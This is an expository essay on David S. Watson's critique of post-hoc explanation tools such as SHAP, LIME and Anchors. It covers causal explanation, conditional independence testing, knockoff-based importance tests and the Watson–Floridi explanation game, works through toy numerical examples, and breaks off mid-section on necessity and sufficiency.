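# David S. Watson on the limits of post-hoc explanation in machine learning

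## The question an explanation of a prediction should answer

David S. Watson is a philosopher and statistician of machine learning who studies what it takes to explain the output of a complex statistical model. Banks, hospitals and courts rely on black boxes, models whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists have built many tools for post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to account for a trained model's outputs. The field is called interpretable machine learning (IML) or explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Watson thinks its most popular tools often don't make clear what they explain, and he has spent much of his career trying to repair them.

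According to Watson's CV, he earned a philosophy degree at Dartmouth College in 2011, finished an Oxford doctorate in January 2021 and worked at University College London until he joined King's College London in September 2022. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Matt Kusner supervised his doctorate. King's College London's staff page *David Watson* lists him as Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Informatics. In his thesis, *Explaining black box algorithms* (2021), Watson demands that explanations be "causal, pragmatic, and severely tested". His argument starts with the causal requirement and builds on it.

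### What the tools produce

A supervised model is a function, f, that a computer learns from examples. Each example pairs a list of inputs, x, with a known outcome, y, such as a patient's test results and the disease the patient turned out to have. A learning algorithm searches a large family of functions for the one whose predictions have the least error on these examples, by some chosen measure. That function can then predict the outcome for a new x. It can achieve low error by exploiting regularities in the examples, whether or not they reflect causes.

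Post-hoc tools fall into three main families, and a toy model helps to compare them. Suppose a model outputs 1 (disease) if a patient has both a raised heart rate and a raised level of some blood protein, and 0 otherwise. Half of all patients have the raised heart rate, one in ten has the raised protein, and the two are independent. A patient with both gets the diagnosis and asks why.

A feature attribution gives each input variable (each "feature") a score for its part in the prediction. LIME, one of the two best-known tools of this kind, generates artificial inputs near the patient's own, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting nearby points more heavily. The weights are the explanation. The other, SHAP, rests on the Shapley value, a device from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. A feature's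 Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all the sets of other features it could join. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, write it for feature j, out of d features, as

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the patient's values and the others vary. (Strictly, one subtracts the overall average from v, which leaves the differences unchanged.) The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j.

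In the toy model, the average output is 0.05 with nothing fixed, 0.10 with the heart rate fixed, 0.50 with the protein fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Both fractions equal one half, so heart rate scores ½(0.10 − 0.05) + ½(1 − 0.50) = 0.275, and the protein scores ½(0.50 − 0.05) + ½(1 − 0.10) = 0.675. The two scores add up to exactly 0.95, the gap between this patient's output and the average, which is part of the method's appeal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only attribution with this property and three others: features that contribute equally score equally, features that contribute nothing score zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores.

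Rule lists are sets of if-then statements. The Anchors algorithm looks for conditions that the patient meets and under which the model gives the same output with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9, while everything else varies. Among the rules that meet this threshold, it selects the one that covers the most cases. In the toy model, "raised heart rate" alone yields the diagnosis only 10% of the time and "raised protein" alone 50%, so the algorithm has to report both.

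A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. The user chooses how to measure the size of a change, and the tool searches for the smallest one that flips the output. Here, either a normal heart rate or a normal protein level alone would flip the output.

All three answers are correct, and they are easy to confuse. The model treats the protein and heart rate findings in exactly the same way, and normalising either one removes the diagnosis. But the protein scores almost two and a half times as high because raised protein is rarer, so the patient might wrongly conclude that heart rate hardly matters. If the patient wanted to know what would change the result, these scores answer a different question.

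### "All IML is causal"

In the section "All IML is causal" of *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) proposes that all these tools are meant to answer a single question. In his example, a model trained on a large body of biomedical data diagnoses a man named Jack with a rare disease, though Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile. The treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. When Jack and his doctor, Dr Jill, ask for the reason, the company that licenses the software tells them to accept the diagnosis because the model is very accurate.

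Most people would find that reply unsatisfactory. Watson says this is because Jack and Jill want an answer to what he calls question Q: why did model f predict this outcome, as opposed to some alternative, for this input? The phrase "as opposed to" introduces the contrast implicit in a "why" question, which is the other outcome the asker has in mind. Jack wants to know why the model returned the rare disease rather than a clean bill of health.

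Watson takes his standard for what counts as an answer from the philosopher James Woodward, who in 2003 set three conditions on a causal explanation. One is accuracy, which requires the facts and the generalisation that connects them to be at least approximately right. In Jack's case, the heart rate in his file must be the one the model received, and the model must respond to heart rate as the explanation describes.

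The generalisation must also imply that setting the explaining variable to its actual value yields the actual outcome. If the explanation cites Jack's heart rate, entering that heart rate and leaving the rest of his file unchanged must produce the diagnosis. Finally, there must be some other value that would have changed the outcome, and the generalisation must correctly describe that change. For example, Jill could enter a lower heart rate and change nothing else. If the diagnosis disappears, Watson concludes that heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction. The company's reply fails this last condition because a general statement about accuracy includes no variable that Jill could change.

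Watson also allows Jill to look for a real patient who resembles Jack but received a different diagnosis. This is weaker than editing the file unless the two patients differ in only one input. If they differ in four, Jill can't tell from the comparison which of the four made the difference.

In these conditions, "setting" a variable means giving it a value from outside, and the result can differ from what one sees when the variable merely happens to have that value. Watson gives the example of a drug that all men and no women take. Suppose, for illustration, that the drug does nothing, and that 80% of men and 40% of women recover. The records then show 80% recovery with the drug and 40% without it. More records of this kind could not show whether the drug or the patient's sex explains the difference, because every man takes the drug and no woman does. If a coin toss instead decides who takes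 the drug, in a population that is half male, each group contains equal numbers of men and women. Then 60% recover in both groups, and the drug no longer appears to help.

A structural causal model represents this with unobserved background conditions that have a probability distribution, a set of observed variables, and an equation that determines each observed variable from its direct causes. In the drug case, one equation makes drug-taking depend on sex, and another makes recovery depend on sex, the drug and background luck. A graph of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Intervening on the drug means replacing the equation for drug-taking with a fixed value, which removes the arrow from sex to drug and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the resulting probability of recovery as P(Y | do(X = 1)), where "do" marks the intervention.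 In the example this probability is 0.6, while the ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | X = 1), is 0.8.

Causal questions are hard in medicine. A pattern that has held so far may stop holding, or an unmeasured factor may lie behind it, as sex did in the drug example. And nobody can watch the same patient both take a drug and not take it. Watson points out that none of these problems seem to arise for someone studying a model that is static (it does not retrain while in use), deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and easy to query. The model will behave tomorrow as it does today. Jill chooses the inputs herself, so no hidden factor can determine them. She can also run Jack's file both with and without the raised heart rate. She can therefore infer causes by changing inputs and comparing outputs. But what she learns concerns the model and may not hold for Jack's body,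 and this gap causes much of the trouble Watson goes on to diagnose.

### How much of the claim holds up

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that "causal" is the wrong word for explanations of a model's predictions. A trained model, he argues, is a mathematical function, and the software that implements it is an abstract specification. Causes operate only in the particular computer that runs the software. Buijsman names Watson and Floridi among those who apply the causal framework anyway. But he finds that a change to a model's input still meets every clause of Woodward's definition of an intervention once the word "cause" is removed.

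Buijsman then has to account for the direction of explanation. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, but a mathematical dependence can run both ways, and counterfactual tools work backwards from a desired output to an input. He appeals to the order of steps in any actual run of the program. Watson seems to need to change little more than a label to accommodate this view. On either view, Jill would edit the file and run it again, and the run that produced Jack's diagnosis took place on a physical machine, where Buijsman accepts that there are causes.

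A harder problem is that "All IML is causal", if one takes the heading literally, is difficult to square with Watson's own work. The 2021 paper by Watson and colleagues criticises Galhotra and colleagues for calling non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading". It builds its own framework around those terms and accepts three readings of them. On the logical reading, x is sufficient for y if x implies y. On the probabilistic reading, x is sufficient to the degree that y is likely given x. On the causal reading, x is sufficient to the degree that y would be likely if someone intervened to bring x about. The logical and causal readings can give different results. For example, oxygen is necessary for fire, so fire is logically sufficient for oxygen, but lighting a fire does not produce oxygen.

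Watson evidently saw no conflict, since a footnote in the 2022 article cites the 2021 paper as presenting a tool built to meet Woodward's conditions. The two positions agree in one important case. Suppose Jill holds Jack's heart rate fixed, varies his other inputs at random and records how often the model returns the disease. That frequency is both a conditional probability and the result of an intervention on the model's inputs, so the probabilistic and causal readings give the same number.

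The causal and probabilistic readings differ when the inputs come from hospital records. A model might use only the protein and ignore heart rate, in a hospital where 90% of patients with a raised heart rate also have raised protein. The chance of a diagnosis given a raised heart rate is then 0.9, so heart rate is close to sufficient on the probabilistic reading, even though changing it would not change the model's output. The 0.9 figure correctly answers "what does the model usually return for patients like this?", which someone planning hospital beds might want to know, but it does not answer Q. So the 2021 paper is right to allow non-causal readings, and the 2022 heading should cover only explanations that claim to answer Q.

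Karimi (2026), in *Position*, pushes the causal claim further than Watson does. Karimi divides the field into six questions about data, models and decisions, and offers a proof that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary to answer them all. The necessity result is weaker than it sounds, because Karimi assumes at the start that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model gets at least one answer wrong, but not that every question requires the true model. Jill, for example, can find out what a lower heart rate would do to the prediction without knowing anything about how the disease arises. Karimi also concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

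The contrast in Q has its critics too. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024), a philosopher at the University of Bern, denies that every explanation has a contrast, just as he denies that every explanation is causal. He agrees that contrasts are useful, because they narrow down what the questioner wants to know. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" is one question if the stress falls on Adam and another if it falls on the apple. But someone can simply ask why they got a certain prediction, and if the model is a weighted sum of a few variables, describing the whole model fully answers the question. Someone can also ask which input produced the prediction. Jack might discover that his file contains another patient's heart rate, which would help explain his prediction.

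Watson and colleagues reply to the first of these examples that the contrast may be implicit. A loan applicant usually wants to know why her credit score is below a threshold such as 700, rather than why it is some exact number. One could add that a description of the whole model satisfies everybody because it contains the answer for every possible contrast, and Räz himself notes that full knowledge of a model makes separate counterfactual explanations superfluous. The example of the wrong file can also be put in contrastive form (why this heart rate rather than the correct one), though the contrast adds little there.

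This reply does not answer a further objection from Räz. Q holds the model fixed and varies the outcome, so it leaves out the question of why the hospital used this model rather than another, which might have returned no diagnosis. Jack may have every reason to ask that. Cynthia Rudin's case against black boxes starts from the choice of model. Watson could add a second question that contrasts models, and Woodward's conditions would allow it. But Q would then be one question among several, and he could no longer present it as the central aim of the field.

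A weaker principle, that every explanation must state which question it answers, withstands all of the objections above but is not enough on its own. It does rule out some current practice. A bare list of SHAP scores violates it, since the patient in the toy example could not tell whether 0.275 and 0.675 were shares of a total or showed ways to change the result. But a tool could accurately measure each finding's average contribution relative to the patient population, state that this is what it measures, and still be of no use to a man deciding whether to accept a dangerous treatment.

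Watson's argument needs one more step, which is to tie the question to what the person intends to do with the answer. Anyone who wants to change a prediction, or to contest it by arguing that some input should have made no difference, needs to know what would happen if that input were different. Woodward's conditions still apply in full for those purposes. Jack, the loan applicant and most of the people the tools are supposedly built for are in this position, but the hospital planner can do without a causal answer.

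## Explaining the model or explaining the world, and testing the answer

Jill's edits to Jack's file show only how the model behaves, so Watson distinguishes two levels of explanation. The model level concerns how the algorithm uses its inputs. The system level concerns the part of the world it makes predictions about, in this case Jack's body. Everyone wants accurate explanations, but Watson complains that toolmakers rarely say which level they should be accurate about. Even if a model never errs, an accurate explanation of the model may not be accurate about the system. For example, heart rate could predict the disease perfectly because some unmeasured process drives both, in which case slowing Jack's heart would not cure him.

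In "The Explanation Game" (2020), Watson and Floridi took the algorithm itself as the target of explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, describe it as a game in which two players look for a good local approximation of the model. By 2022 Watson held that the right target depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

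The distinction bears on a long dispute about SHAP. A Shapley value compares the model's average output with and without a feature, so someone has to decide how the left-out features vary. The marginal version lets them vary as they do in the whole population, while the conditional version lets them vary as they do among cases that share the values already fixed. The two versions agree when features are independent, as heart rate and protein were in the toy model.

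As an illustration of what happens otherwise, take two features, X1 and X2. Each equals 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases. The outcome Y always equals X2, but the model reads only X1 and returns its value, so it is right 90% of the time. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, against an average of 0.5. The two versions differ only in the average output when X2 alone is fixed at 1. That average is 0.5 in the marginal version, because X1 still varies freely, and 0.9 in the conditional version, because X1 is usually 1 when X2 is. The scores follow:

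| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3 | ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2 |

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues then developed ways to estimate the conditional averages. Frye's group objected that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that the marginal average is the right quantity. They treat the model as a small causal system whose inputs cause its output. Setting the value of one input doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the marginal average is the result of an intervention.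 The conditional average is not, so it can give a score of 0.2 to a feature that the model never uses.

Watson thinks both sides are right, about different questions. Marginal measures suit audits and troubleshooting, where people want to know what the model has learned. Conditional measures suit discovery, where the model is an instrument for studying something too complex, expensive or risky to probe directly. (Watson also counts Kumar and colleagues among the advocates of conditional scores. According to Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Kumar's group actually saw the existence of two versions as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values.)

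Chen and colleagues had already reached much the same position and supported it with two experiments. In one, they trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans and let hypothetical applicants move their highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time. Predicted risk of default fell much faster when applicants followed the marginal scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what moving the feature to the average removes.

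The other experiment is more informative. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But the model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When the researchers used an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated genes together and spread weight among them, marginal scores did better.

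Watson's division of labour is a good first guide, but the two-feature illustration shows problems with both halves. Suppose X1 is a postcode and X2 is membership of a protected group. The marginal score of 0 correctly shows that the model doesn't read group membership. But an auditor who stopped there would miss that the output matches group membership 90% of the time, so some audits need more than marginal scores. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional scores can expose this hidden dependence, though a simple correlation analysis can too. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more broadly that an explanation "true to the model" removes the model from the setting in which it affects people.

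For discovery, the scores should reflect that only X2 changes the outcome in the world. Scores for the real-world effect would be 0 for X1 and 0.5 for X2, and neither version gives them. The conditional scores even rank X1 above X2, because they still explain the output of a model that uses the wrong variable. At the system level, Watson asks for a structural causal model and conditional tests, not just conditional scores.

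### What a conditional test finds

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. Watson writes the marginal and conditional versions as

$$H_0^m: X_j \perp \{Y, X_{-j}\} \qquad\qquad H_0^c: X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features. The marginal null says that feature j is unrelated both to the outcome and to the other features. The conditional null says that feature j adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. If the marginal null is true, the conditional one must be too, but not the other way round.

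In the illustration, the marginal null is false for both features because they are correlated with each other, yet X2 has a marginal Shapley value of 0. The null is about the data and the score is about the model, so the two are less closely connected than Watson's presentation suggests.

The conditional null works better. Among records with X2 = 1, the outcome is always 1 regardless of X1, so X1 adds no information. Among records with X1 = 1, the outcome varies and always matches X2. With enough data, a conditional independence test would correctly pick out X2 alone.

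The test would fail if X2 and the outcome had a hidden common cause. Suppose an unmeasured gene produces both, and X2 itself does nothing. The records would look the same and the test would pick X2 again, but changing X2 would no longer change the outcome. A measured common cause is less of a problem. Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, simulated a variable C that drives both X and Y. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and records how much worse the predictions get, gave X some importance, while the conditional measure gave it none. If they had left C out of the data, X would have appeared important on both measures.

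Even without hidden causes, a variable can add information about an outcome without being one of its causes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME and both versions of SHAP among the methods that give importance to "suppressors", variables with no association with the outcome that help a model cancel noise in another variable. Suppose a model estimates body weight from a scale reading and the weight of a person's clothes, in a population where clothing weight is unrelated to body weight. Clothing weight alone doesn't help predict body weight, but it does once the scale reading is known. A conditional test would correctly reject the null for clothing weight, even though it has no effect on body weight.

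### Severe tests

Whether an explanation is about the model or the world, Watson wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. He takes his standard from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, who holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Watson summed up this demand in the title of a 2021 talk, "No explanation without inference".

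A test's type I error rate is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its type II error rate is the chance of failing to reject the null hypothesis when it is false. The power of a test is 1 minus its type II error rate.

Suppose a tool reports a rule that it claims preserves the model's prediction more than 90% of the time. An auditor generates random inputs that satisfy the rule and checks the model's output on each. If the rule held only 90% of the time, 29 agreements out of 29 would occur with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, so a perfect run of 29 is just enough to support the claim at the 5% level. But a rule that holds 95% of the time would pass this test only about 23% of the time, so failing it is very weak evidence against the claim. With 200 inputs and a pass mark of 188 agreements, a 90% rule passes about 3% of the time and a 95% rule about 80% of the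 time. This larger test is much more informative and needs only 171 more queries.

LIME and SHAP normally report neither error rate. LIME usually samples artificial inputs, and SHAP usually samples background cases and sets of features, so their scores carry random error. Watson explains that the textbook formulas for standard errors don't apply because the tools use unusual sampling schemes, weights and penalties. Rerunning the tools on resampled data could show how much the scores vary, but it would make them much slower.

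Local linear explanations have a deeper problem that standard errors would not catch: the answer can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Take a model with one input and output x³ − x, and explain its prediction at x = 0 by fitting a straight line to evenly spread points within a distance h. The slope of the best line is 0.6h² − 1, which is −0.85 when h is 0.5, roughly zero when h is 1.29, and +1.4 when h is 2. The same feature therefore gets a negative, near-zero or positive weight, depending on a setting the user may never see. More samples would only make each of these estimates more precise. Watson suggests reporting how the weights and their standard errors change with the size of the neighbourhood, and abandoning the linear explanation if they change drastically.

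Explanations can also vary when researchers retrain the model. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks had the same data and task and differed only in their random starting point. All performed well, yet their maps correlated at only 0.52 on average. Each map may still be correct about its own network, since the networks may really work differently, but the disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who reads one map as a finding about the heart.

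### The conditional predictive impact test

Watson's main attempt to meet his own standard is conditional predictive impact (CPI), a test he developed with the statistician Marvin Wright in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2019). CPI relies on synthetic copies of features called "knockoffs", which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015. A knockoff has the same statistical relations to the other features as the original, but carries no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain.

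The analyst trains a model, runs it on fresh test cases, then replaces the feature of interest with its knockoff and runs the model again without retraining. For each case i, the difference in loss (the size of the prediction error) is

$$\Delta_i = L(f,\tilde z_i) - L(f,z_i)$$

where z̃ᵢ is the case with the knockoff in place. CPI is the expected value of these differences, which the analyst estimates by averaging them. If the original feature helps, the average should be above zero, and a one-sided paired t-test gives a p-value and a confidence bound. For small samples, the analyst instead swaps the "original" and "knockoff" labels within pairs and checks how often the average comes out as large.

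Watson and Wright ran the test on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, with ten features whose effects ranged from none to strong. They used it with linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. For continuous outcomes, the type I error rate stayed at or below the intended 5% with all four, and power reached 100%, except when they fitted a linear model to nonlinear data. One rival method, paired with random forests, had type I error rates of up to 100%. Another controlled type I error but had almost no power on nonlinear data. CPI was more powerful than the original knockoff procedure when features were independent, and less powerful when neighbouring features had correlations above 0.5.

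They also applied the test to 94 breast cancer samples. It linked 660 of 2,609 gene sets to an aggressive subtype, while two standard tools linked 137 and 74. It is hard to say how many of the extra findings are correct. The test picked out 24 of the 73 gene sets that came from breast cancer research (33%), modestly more than the 25% it picked out overall.

CPI also depends heavily on the model. In the two-feature illustration, a well-trained model would use X2 and make no mistakes. Replacing X2 with a fresh draw from its distribution given X1 would raise the error rate to 18%, so X2 would have a CPI of 0.18. With the model that uses only X1, X2 has a CPI of zero because swapping it cannot change the predictions. X1 also has a CPI of zero, because its knockoff matches the outcome in 90% of cases, just as X1 does. The test then finds neither feature important, although X2 completely determines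 the outcome. Watson and Wright acknowledge that a poor model or poor knockoffs can ruin both error rates.

Their simulations used only continuous features. Blesch and colleagues generated knockoffs one feature at a time to extend the test to data that mix numbers and categories. They report good error control and high power in simulations. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, offers the test with knockoffs or with another sampler that handles mixed data.

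Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) raise more basic objections in *Semi-knockoffs*, a successor to this work. They note that CPI controls type I error only asymptotically, as the sample grows without limit. They also argue that t-tests are invalid for conditional importance measures of this type, because the variance of the differences vanishes when a feature is irrelevant. In the extreme case of the model that uses only X2, swapping X1 changes no prediction, so every difference is zero and the t-statistic is zero divided by zero. Watson and Wright's simulations suggest that this did little harm in the settings they tried, but they don't guarantee the same elsewhere.

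Reyero Lobo and colleagues create two replacements for the feature, one predicted from the other features alone and one from those features plus the outcome, with random variation added to both. If the feature is irrelevant given the others, the two replacements have the same distribution and the model should do equally well with each. A rank-based test then controls type I error at any sample size, without requiring separate test data. The exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the true averages behind the predictions. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, and the argument for error control then relies partly on a conjecture.

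*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends conditional testing to sequential tests, and *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) extends it to large pretrained models for tabular data.

In 2023, Watson and several co-authors used Shapley values to explain a model's uncertainty rather than its prediction. Each score measures how much a feature contributes to the entropy, or spread, of the possible outcomes for a given case. They linked these scores to conditional independence and proposed tests for them that control error rates.

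### Two impossibility results

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no conditional independence test is both valid in every case and generally powerful. If a test's type I error rate is at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies the null, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

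The theorem assumes that the conditioning variable is continuous and that the analyst knows nothing else about the distribution. With a continuous variable, almost no two cases share a value, so the analyst has to compare cases with similar values and assume that they behave similarly. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-feature illustration because its features are binary, so one can split the records and test within each half. Testing is also possible when the analyst knows how the feature depends on the others.

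Severe tests are therefore much easier to run at the model level. The auditor with 200 queries needs only a stated way to generate inputs, not a theory of the world. At the system level, a severe test usually requires assumptions about the data, and its error rates are only as reliable as those assumptions.

The other result concerns the attributions themselves. Someone might use a feature's score to decide between two claims about the model near a given input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) prove that, in the worst case, no way of reading the score beats random guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the gap between this output and the average) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function).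 These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, but not LIME.

The proof also requires continuous features, a comparison population with some members outside the neighbourhood in question, and a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. With only one feature, completeness means that the score equals the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two models both output 0.5 for Jack and average 0.3 over everyone, so both give a score of 0.2. One model's output can rise near Jack's feature value while the other's falls, provided the models differ elsewhere to keep their averages equal. Error bars would not help, because the theorem holds even when the tool computes the scores exactly.

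The worst case may not be typical, so the researchers also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The impossibility result does not extend to linear models, where SHAP recovers the model's behaviour, which explains why marginal scores worked so well for the loan applicants. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features together.

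Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question and then querying the model directly. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Jill uses the same method, with a single query, when she edits Jack's file.

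## Fitting the explanation to the person who asks

Most people who want an explanation from a model have a decision to make and only a rough question. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi describe how two cooperating players could get from that question to a useful answer.

### How the game works

Alice has a prediction she doesn't understand. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads a handwritten 1 as a 7. Alice states the outcome she expected (a 1) and the terms she wants the answer in, such as lines and curves rather than pixels. She also lists the actions open to her, the causes she suspects, how likely she thinks each cause is, and what each action would be worth to her if each cause were the true one.

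Bob helps Alice and can query the model as often as he likes. He first translates its inputs into her terms. If she cares about something the model doesn't take as an input, such as race in a model that uses postcodes, he has to estimate it with a second model. He then queries the original model many times and trains a simpler one, perhaps a rule list or a weighted sum, to reproduce its outputs, usually with more weight on cases like hers.

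Alice asks "what if" questions about Bob's model, such as whether it would still classify a digit as a 7 without the horizontal line through it. Bob gives her each answer along with the model's error rate. After enough questions, she can predict the answers herself, at least roughly. She then revises her beliefs about the causes and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is its average payoff weighted by how likely she thinks each cause is.

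Watson and Floridi score the result on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. They measure accuracy by the error of Bob's model in imitating the black box. They measure simplicity by Alice's error in predicting the outputs of Bob's model, so it depends on who Alice is. Bob could write out the full formula of a neural network, which would be perfectly accurate and would meet Woodward's conditions, but Alice could predict nothing from it without running the program. Relevance is the expected utility of Alice's best action once she has heard the explanation.

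An explanation is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative beats it on one score without doing worse on another. Alice chooses from this frontier. If nothing on it meets her minimum standards, she can lower them or start a new round with different inputs.

Given enough data, the players are almost certain to reach the frontier if three conditions hold. Both must choose their models from families of limited complexity (finite "VC dimension"), so that errors measured on samples approach the true errors. The available information must be enough to determine the effect of every change Alice asks about. Alice must be rational and update her beliefs by Bayes's theorem. Each round can run reasonably fast except for Bob's translation step, because p features have 2ᵖ subsets he could work with, and only knowledge of the context can narrow them down.

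### The bank's convenient reason

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, in a place where the law protects race but not wealth. The bank turns down Alice, who is poor and black, and cites her finances. This explanation is accurate and simple, but citing her race would be just as accurate and simple, and her race matters far more to Alice and to regulators. Watson and Floridi use the term "counterfactual eclipse" for cases like this, where a true explanation that is no use to the person hides one that she could act on.

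Each reason amounts to a rule that imitates the bank:

| Applicant | Bank's decision | "Wealth" rule | "Race" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, wealthy | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| White, poor | Approve | Deny | Approve |
| Black, wealthy | Approve | Approve | Deny |
| Black, poor | Deny | Deny | Deny |

If the four types are equally common, each rule is wrong a quarter of the time, an error of 0.25. Alice can follow either rule perfectly, so the rules tie on simplicity too.

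The two explanations differ in relevance. Alice is deciding whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 to her if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, and not suing is worth 0. She starts out thinking the two causes equally likely, and Watson and Floridi stipulate that hearing either explanation raises her belief in it to 0.9. If she hears that she was denied for wealth, suing has an expected utility of 0.9(−1) + 0.1(5) = −0.4, so she doesn't sue and gets 0. If she hears that she was denied for race, suing has an expected utility of 0.1(−1) + 0.9(5) = 4.4, so she sues. The race explanation is therefore more relevant, and the two are equal on the other criteria.

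### Relevance or a welcome belief?

The example is good evidence that accuracy and simplicity aren't enough. The scoring rule is less convincing because it treats wealth and race as rival causes, although both made a difference. The bank would have approved Alice if she had been either white or wealthy. Nothing in either explanation justifies 90% confidence in one cause over the other.

The rule also measures how good Alice's prospects look to her, not how much the explanation helps her choose. In another of the paper's examples, Jones is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With a 50% chance of rain, taking it is worth 0 and leaving it −1, so he takes it. A forecast then puts the chance of rain at 10%, which makes taking it worth −0.8 and leaving it −0.2, so he leaves it. He is better off by 0.6 than if he had still taken it. But his best action is now worth −0.2 instead of 0, so the relevance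 rule would rank the forecast below a remark containing no information.

The usual measure of the value of information would rank the bank's wealth explanation above the race explanation for Alice, even though the wealth explanation misleads her. Before she hears either one, suing is worth 0.5(−1) + 0.5(5) = 2, so she plans to sue. The race explanation doesn't change her plan. The wealth explanation persuades her not to sue, a gain of 0.4 by her new beliefs. But race did make a difference, and she had a good case. Showing what is wrong with the bank's answer requires judging her action by the facts rather than by what she now believes.

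If a second bank lent on wealth alone, "denied for race" would be wrong for half of all applicants and "denied for wealth" for none. If the explanations affected Alice's beliefs as before, the false one would still score 4.4 on relevance and stay on the frontier. The game has two safeguards. Alice can insist on a minimum accuracy, and a rational Alice who hears Bob's error rate shouldn't end up 90% confident. Watson and Floridi note that she will tend to choose well if her probabilities are well calibrated, but their score doesn't measure calibration. A better rule would score the actual payoff of the action that the explanation leads her to take. Under that rule, if a suit succeeds whenever race made a difference, the race explanation would score 5 at the first bank and −1 at the second, while the wealth explanation would score 0 at both.

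Watson and Floridi answer two other objections. The first is that no real person has a complete list of actions, probabilities and utilities. They reply that idealisations such as frictionless planes have served science well, that vague starting points can improve from round to round, and that "Alice" and "Bob" may be teams of people and machines. The second is that anything goes if standards of simplicity and relevance are subjective. They reply that the scores are a matter of fact once Alice's question, beliefs and aims are fixed. This is a fair answer to the charge of relativism, but it doesn't help with the relevance score, which still measures Alice's hopes, however precisely.

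### Necessity and sufficiency

The framework that Watson and colleagues published in 2021 handles preferences more safely, because they come in only after a reason has passed a factual test. A "factor" c is any property that a case z either has or lacks, such as being white. Its probabilities of sufficiency and necessity for an outcome y are

$$PS(c,y)=P\big(f(z)=y \mid c(z)=1\big) \qquad PN(c,y)=P\big(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y\big)$$

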